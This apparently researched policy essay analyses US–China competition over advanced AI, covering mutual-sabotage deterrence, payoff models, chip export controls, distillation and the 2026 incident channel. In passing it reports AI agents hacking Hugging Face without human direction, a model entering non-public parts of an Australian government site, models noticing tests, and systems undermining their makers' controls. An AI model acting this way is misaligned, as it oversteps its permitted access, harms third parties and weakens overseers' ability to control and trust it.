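*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They also fear a race but don't expect governments to stop voluntarily. They argue that armies want the same abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

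Hendrycks and colleagues propose to rely on threats instead. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then secretly tamper with a model's training, then launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

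A threat like this can restrain a government that doesn't believe in the common danger, such as the one that put d at 1.5 and raced whatever its rival did. Suppose successful sabotage prevents the disaster and leaves each side with a payoff of 1. If sabotage has more than a 20 percent chance of success, racing alone is worth less than 3, so the government waits.

Its rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Sabotage with an even chance of success would raise the rival's payoff from −1.5 to −0.25. If a war would lower its payoff by 100, a 1.25 percent chance of starting one would cancel that gain. But if losing the race would lower its payoff by a further 50, it could accept a 26 percent chance of war. MAIM is therefore credible mainly among governments that think losing the race would be a disaster, and those governments are also the most likely to start a war over it.

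Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make the standoff safer by telling each other which projects would provoke which response, putting large data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to bury them out of reach, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the superpowers vulnerable. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to admit inspectors, who could show that a data centre was only running consumer services. AI systems might do some of this inspection and report a simple verdict without exposing secrets.

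Rendall and colleagues are not sure that cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that a government might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard deterrence as promising but think it would slow AI down without stopping it for good. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

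Rival powers would struggle to judge AI training that is hidden from them. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a training run that crosses some dangerous threshold may look like any other. If Washington mistook a software fault in a failed run for sabotage, it might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Training runs often fail unpredictably, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover, but it also makes false accusations more likely.

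In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become better at withstanding whatever happens, including attacks by a rival with advanced AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This resilience would help an agreement in one way, because a country that could survive its rival's betrayal could take more of a chance on the rival's promises. But if its defences also halved the harm it expected from an accident, from 3 to 1.5, the country would lose its own reason to wait.

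### What experts and officials believe

Because so much depends on d, informed estimates of it are useful. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 5 percent. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If a disaster means a loss of 30, a researcher with the median estimate would race in the simple model, and many others would consider waiting.

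That comparison is rough because the survey asked about AI in general, while d includes only the danger that racing adds. Someone who thinks AI will ruin us however slowly we build it should give d a low value. The answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since.

The probability of a disaster also doesn't settle how bad it would be. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk below that. For a risk of three in a million to give a d of 2, the harm from the disaster would have to be about 670,000 on the same scale. A government that counted extinction as only ten or twenty times worse than losing the race would tolerate a far greater risk.

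More than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. According to the report, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at some of them, such as working on their own for long periods. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Lim and Kok (2026) recount in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without human direction. The hack made a serious accident easier to imagine.

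Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a research group that tests AI for dangerous abilities. In October they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They found the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

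Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. The group again judged that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that its models notice tests more often than the company believes. All this suggests that d is small for today's models. If they are safe mainly because they are weak, though, d should rise as racing powers improve them.

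Some Chinese and Western scientists have agreed about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for humanity, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their makers' controls. People who attend such meetings are likely to be worried already, so the statements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

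Chinese official texts use similar language. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control. A framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024 warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. A revision a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. However, these documents are guidance, and they list loss of control among many concerns, including threats to political stability.

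It is harder to tell how much these beliefs affect what China does. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public. But in 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

American policy has moved back and forth. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and the next month the United States and China both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that warned of catastrophic harm. Roussel and colleagues take events like these as signs that governments are growing more worried. They give less weight to what came next. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in September 2026 he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That same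 month, however, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda.

### Is the danger exaggerated, or useful to a rival?

Many people think d is small because superintelligence is far off or may never come. In an essay for RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, James Fearon asked how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. He also doubted that even a superintelligence could easily disarm a nuclear power, since countermeasures would be available. Others point out that manufacturing and government purchasing would slow any explosion of progress, however brilliant the ideas. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

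If Fearon is right to doubt that superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons, an uncontrolled system would be less dangerous, but winning the race would also be worth less. A sceptic who thinks AI is too weak to threaten humanity would therefore find it hard to argue that the United States must do whatever it takes to win. A more consistent position is that AI will matter about as much as other important technologies, so ordinary competition is tolerable and a grand agreement is unnecessary.

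Another objection is that a country may talk about danger to slow down its rival. Beijing says it takes safety seriously, but Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. In the simple model, a government that puts d at 1.5 expects −0.5 from a joint race and 3.5 from racing alone, so it would gain 4 if alarming speeches persuaded its rival to wait. A government that sincerely put d at 5 would make the same speeches, so the rival could not tell the two apart by their speeches.

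Americans can also have mixed motives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people associated with the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which want to avoid regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slowdown to improve safety and warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He may well believe both, but a slowdown that preserved the American lead would also benefit his company.

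Governments can take small steps before deciding whether the other side is sincere. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that a proposed system for reporting AI incidents would require the two sides to recognise their shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Giving up a valuable model is much riskier. If Washington put d at 3 and the chance that Beijing would wait at 60 percent, it should wait too. If it put that chance at 40 percent, it should race. Beijing would give better evidence of its sincerity than another speech if it held back one of China's best models until the model passed a safety test, at real cost to the company that built it.

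## How do Taiwan, chips and model copying limit cooperation?

Chinese developers are short of the chips needed to train and run AI, partly because of American export controls. A Chinese company that held back its best model for safety tests would therefore lose time it could not easily make up. Most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own, so the rivals' technology dispute and their oldest territorial dispute involve many of the same factories.

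### The island that makes the chips

Taiwan earns over 60 percent of the world's revenue from foundries, which make chips that other companies design, according to the US Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. It also does more than 90 percent of leading-edge chip manufacturing. One company, TSMC, does most of this work and makes the AI chips that Nvidia designs. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) calls the island a chokepoint for the world economy because even a few days without its chips would affect the supply and price of many products.

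Beijing's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry. The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and the Nationalists retreated to Taiwan, which the government in Beijing has never ruled. Beijing's leaders have vowed ever since to take control of the island, by diplomacy or by force. The United States recognises Beijing and not Taipei, but has not endorsed Beijing's claim. It sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend the island.

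Trump has yet to approve a $14 billion package of missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons for Taiwan that Congress backed in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). He has said the deal could be a "negotiating chip" with Beijing. This departs from past practice, since the Reagan administration assured Taiwan in 1982 that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales.

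In May 2026 Xi warned Trump that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington mishandled Taiwan. He was milder in Shenzhen in November, saying that the United States should "keep doing the right thing", in Xinhua's English version. The word "keep" suggests that he approved of something Washington was already doing, perhaps the delay to the weapons. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, which is long-standing American wording and weaker than the outright opposition Beijing has sought. Hours before Xinhua published these remarks, Taiwan's government said that the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

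China would probably not gain a working chip industry by invading Taiwan, because TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, software and materials that would stop arriving. A war could also cut off the United States, whose companies would keep their existing data centres but struggle to expand them. American controls bar TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, according to Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, so those companies have even less to lose than their American rivals if the factories close.

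This is a weak reason to start a war, because China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan and would be risking a nuclear conflict, but it removes one reason for restraint. It would matter more if Beijing expected American AI to shift the military balance soon, since neither side could then rely on the other's promises about the island (the commitment problem again).

The US government wants more of the production at home. Hart reports that TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, on ten chip factories and two plants for advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory together. Trump predicted in July that America's share of the chip market would reach 50 percent. According to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC was building or planning 16 plants in Taiwan, a number the United States could not match.

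David Feith, a former White House official, also thinks Taiwan will be irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that he urged both governments to improve deterrence and warned Taiwan against spending too little on defence. If the Arizona plants eventually replaced much of Taiwan's output, a war would do less damage to the American economy, and Taiwan might worry that Washington had less reason to protect it.

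### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of chips above a performance limit and the machines used to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips just below the limit, and officials tightened the rules a year later. Morrison Foerster says the controls have since expanded "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy of the model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

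Trump has both tightened and relaxed the controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The administration reversed that decision in the summer and asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. American companies could already buy better chips than the H200. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that there had been few orders for it.

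Chinese companies could also rent time on American chips in data centres abroad, because the controls covered shipping a chip but not using it over the internet. This gap became a scandal in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export laws, amid suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

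The rule that took effect on 19 November covers rented chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so a customer reaches the threshold with roughly 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, and those already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

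The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

Many in Congress want to go further. The House has passed its own bill on remote access. ABC News reports that senators have proposed reviewing licences for advanced chips, tracking chips after sale, and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Trump is more ambivalent. He suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed action over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." BIS, part of Lutnick's department, made a point of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

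Chinese developers were already short of computing power. Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) describes reports that in November DeepSeek capped free users' daily use and cut off their long conversations. The new rule could make the shortage much worse. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

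### Rare earths and home-made chips

China has its own chokepoint because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to pause production. In October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths and allowed officials to review sales of rare earths for use in advanced chips case by case.

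Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both suspensions were due to run until November 2026, when ABC News still described a "fragile" truce on trade. The exchange showed that Washington will relax technology controls if the consequences of keeping them are serious enough. Lutnick's reported caution over Megaspeed, if Trump was right about it, suggests the same.

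Beijing is also spending to become independent of foreign chips. Hart puts its main chipmaker, SMIC, one to two generations behind TSMC. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China plans to invest $532 billion in AI computing over five years, and that DeepSeek intends to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. These are plans, and a trade-news site is weak evidence for figures this large. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he has an interest in saying that the controls work.

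Independent measurements partly support him. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The national gap in data centres is smaller. In September *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China against 56 in the United States, or about 43 percent as much.

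The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments, and a gigawatt supports less AI computation when the chips are less efficient. Together they still suggest that China is much better supplied with buildings and electricity than with good chips. The totals are uncertain, since Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of fifteen.

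### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies' models are only about three months behind on Raschka's index, even though the companies have much less computing power. American officials attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. The developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers, and trains a "student" model to produce answers like them, all without needing the teacher's weights.

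In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used distillation to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times, according to the Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation still takes computing power, and it cannot reproduce everything the original model can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

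Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies made millions of requests to American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and distillation was the core of their development strategy. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

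The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both first came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3.

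China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a normal technique and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The spokesperson accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and promised countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

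American officials had already raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

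Their disagreement bears on whether the United States could slow down without losing too much of its lead. If Chinese progress depends mainly on American models' answers, an American company that held back its newest model would also deprive its Chinese rivals of their best training material, and a pause would shrink the lead less than its opponents fear. If distillation is one factor among several, Chinese developers could keep advancing during the pause. So officials who blame copying for most of China's progress weaken a common argument against American restraint. They could still reply that a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. They might also expect copying to become less useful. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the gains might not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns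 to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Efforts to stop copying could hinder joint safety work. Scientists who test a model for dangerous behaviour send it large numbers of unusual questions, much as someone distilling it would. The agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A Chinese safety researcher who received altered answers might draw the wrong conclusions about the model, and would have little reason to trust American data afterwards.

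### Does an American lead help or hinder a deal?

Supporters of chip controls argue that safety takes time, which only a country with a comfortable lead can spare. Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of how much time the controls could gain. Suppose Chinese developers now release a model every six months and keep pace with the Americans. If they released one only every twelve months, with the same improvement per model, they would fall six months further behind every year. After a year, the present gap of about three months would grow to nine, and American laboratories could spend six months on extra tests while keeping today's lead. This estimate is probably too high, since a company that waits a year may well release a bigger improvement. Any safety benefit also depends on American laboratories using the time for tests.

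Bessent argues, mainly with hacking in mind, that America's lead in AI is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kimi's poor score on the government hacking test partly supports this, because defenders with a better model may find software flaws first. But a better model does not protect a hospital that has not used it to fix its software, and attackers need only a model good enough to break into those hospitals.

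A third argument is that controls give Washington something to trade. China wants them lifted, so the United States could offer access to chips in return for safety commitments and withdraw that access if China broke them. This would give AI agreements a penalty well short of war, which they otherwise lack. The Busan truce shows that both governments will bargain over controls of this kind, though there they traded them for supplies rather than safety commitments.

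A more ambitious case for a lead is much harder to reconcile with a deal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that because AI can help build better AI, a temporary advantage might become durable, and that well-enforced export controls would largely determine whether China kept up. A Chinese official who took this seriously would conclude that a pause under present conditions could leave China permanently behind.

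Critics of the controls think many in Beijing have already reached that conclusion. If so, an American proposal to limit training would look to them like one more way to hold China back. The commerce ministry's talk of monopoly is weak evidence for this view, since Beijing would complain about the controls whatever it believed. The small number of H200 orders is stronger evidence. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences are available, which means they are accepting worse performance now to depend less on Washington later. Another possible explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Huawei's sales.

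It is harder to establish whether the controls caused this drive for independence. Huang, then running Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred on his Chinese competitors. But he wanted to sell chips in China, and Beijing had been subsidising its own chipmakers since long before 2022. The controls probably gave Huawei customers, because Chinese AI companies that preferred Nvidia's chips had little reason to use weaker ones until they could no longer rely on getting Nvidia's. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US*, adds that China can compete by using AI widely in its economy, which limits on the very best chips may slow less.

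An agreement would also be harder to check if China made its own advanced chips. As long as the best chips come from one Taiwanese company, inspectors could use its sales records as a starting point for estimating who has how many. They would have no such records for chips that China made and used at home.

The models of AI races described earlier partly support both camps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more care as its lead grows. But Roussel and colleagues found that it takes a greater fear of disaster to make a trailing country pause than to make the leader pause. Controls that widen the gap may therefore make American laboratories safer and Chinese ones more reckless. Which effect is larger depends on how close the Chinese laboratories are to building something dangerous.

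So far the controls have not ended official contact on AI. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in its statement on distillation but also welcomed an AI dialogue, and Xi called for coordination in Shenzhen despite the remote-access rule. Taiwan has been more disruptive, since China suspended several sets of talks over it in 2022. The chip dispute could still get worse. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente between the two presidents.

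Judging by Beijing's purchases so far, I think the critics have the stronger argument about trust. But the shortages at DeepSeek and Moonshot show that the controls still let Washington offer something China needs. That advantage will shrink as Huawei improves. Congress could also make it harder to use, because Beijing would concede less in return for a licence that legislators might block.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would suit a bargain over AI safety better than selling them. Washington cannot take back an Nvidia H200 chip once it is in Shanghai, but it could license a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company only while the company completed agreed safety tests. Beijing would dislike its companies depending on access that Washington could end. But the company would have a continuing reason to complete the tests, and each government would risk only a few months of computing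 at a time.

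## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026 the United States and China had neither signed a treaty on AI nor made a deal to exchange chips for safety tests. They had issued several statements, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations, and agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. How much each of these is worth depends partly on whether it binds either government, whether the other side can check compliance, whether keeping it requires a government to give anything up, and whether it specifies who must act and when.

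### From Bletchley to Beijing

The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 was the first statement on the dangers of advanced AI that both governments signed, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, from the most capable models. The signatories promised to identify the risks they shared and to write their own policies, but accepted no limit on any model. The next day the United States and some of its partners, but not China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

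In November 2023, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva for a day in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

The two delegations seem to have come to Geneva for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, that treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing seemed to see them more as one pillar of the wider relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks.

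The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. Washington could accept the Chinese resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", despite its own restrictions on chip sales to China, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind create no legal duties. Neither resolution covers military uses.

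Biden and Xi made the most specific promise of the Biden years in November 2024, when they met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments reported the nuclear commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

Under Trump, the United States moved away from international statements about AI. In February 2025 China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. In July the White House published a plan for winning the AI race, which included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later Premier Li Qiang presented China's own action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in that city. The Chinese plan covered safety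 as well as data, computing power and help for poorer countries. China offered it to all countries, but the United States had not agreed to any part of it.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. A month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States voted against the list of experts chosen for the panel.

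When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement a few days later, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date, agenda or participants. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much to expect from the new channels for consultation.

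### Two versions of the September agreement

In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each side suspected that warnings about AI served the other. An AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly quit Anthropic, accusing it and other companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of several American AI companies had called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed such fears as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state-backed media accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

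China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description omits the earlier talks in Geneva, which diplomats and security officials led. Trade officials can bargain over tariffs and technology together, which may help them reach an agreement, but a dispute over tariffs could also disrupt the AI talks.

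Trump and Xi then approved both the dialogue and the incident channel, and each government published its own account. The American one is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on 25 September. The Chinese State Council published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the relevant passages of both:

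| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Subject** | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

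The two texts match closely, so officials probably negotiated most of the wording. The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

The channel's scope depends on what "SI" (superintelligence) means. Nobody has announced a superintelligence in the researchers' stricter sense, so under that definition there would be nothing to report through a channel for "SI incidents". Trump's broader usage gives the two texts the same scope for now, but a later American official who wanted to keep an accident quiet could choose the narrower definition.

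The difference between the American "by" November and the Chinese "in" November matters less. Only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October, but both deadlines had passed by the end of November.

At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military communications to prevent crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which found the one-page Chinese statement light on details. Neither text explains how this military link would relate to the AI channel. An AI malfunction on a warship would seem to fall under both, and an officer with a few minutes to decide should not have to work out which line to use.

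### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert. On 17 November, almost two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents each side should report, or what should happen after an alert.

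A case from June 2026 shows why it is difficult to set a threshold for when one government should notify the other. During an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Washington would not have needed to notify Beijing if the threshold were serious harm, but it would have if the threshold were a model acting outside the limits its developers set, even though the website belonged to neither country. Beijing could reasonably have wanted to know, since the same model might have tried a Chinese website next.

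In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A warning could prevent this, but only if the recipient believes it.

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and Chinese officials at first see a 30 percent chance that it is an accident. They expect Washington to call after 80 percent of accidents. They also expect a call after 40 percent of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. If Washington calls, the chance that it was an accident rises to

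(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46

If Washington does not call, it falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.125

A call from Washington helps, although Beijing would still think an attack slightly more likely than an accident. The call would be more convincing if it came with something an attacker would not share, such as the means of stopping the agent. Silence is the greater danger, because once a channel exists, an American government that is merely slow to call makes its own accident look like an attack. Without a channel, Beijing would have continued to put the chance of an accident at 30 percent.

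A government cannot report an incident until its companies have told it, so how quickly it can do so depends on domestic reporting rules. A California law of 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days may be adequate for a regulator, but it is far too long for a crisis between nuclear powers. Chinese rules require companies to report serious network security incidents within hours, but they were not written for a model that escapes its developers' control.

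The Chinese side seems to have wanted more precision. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said that time had been too short in September and that the two countries planned to take up the details in November. The commentary lists three topics. The first is a common scale of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The second is what each side must report through the incident channel, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. The third is a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

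If this account is accurate, Beijing wants much more than the published agreement contains, especially consequences for a government that stays silent. But the sources are anonymous, and such an account can make Beijing look like the more serious party. Beijing's wish to involve more countries also conflicts with Trump's opposition to global rules.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

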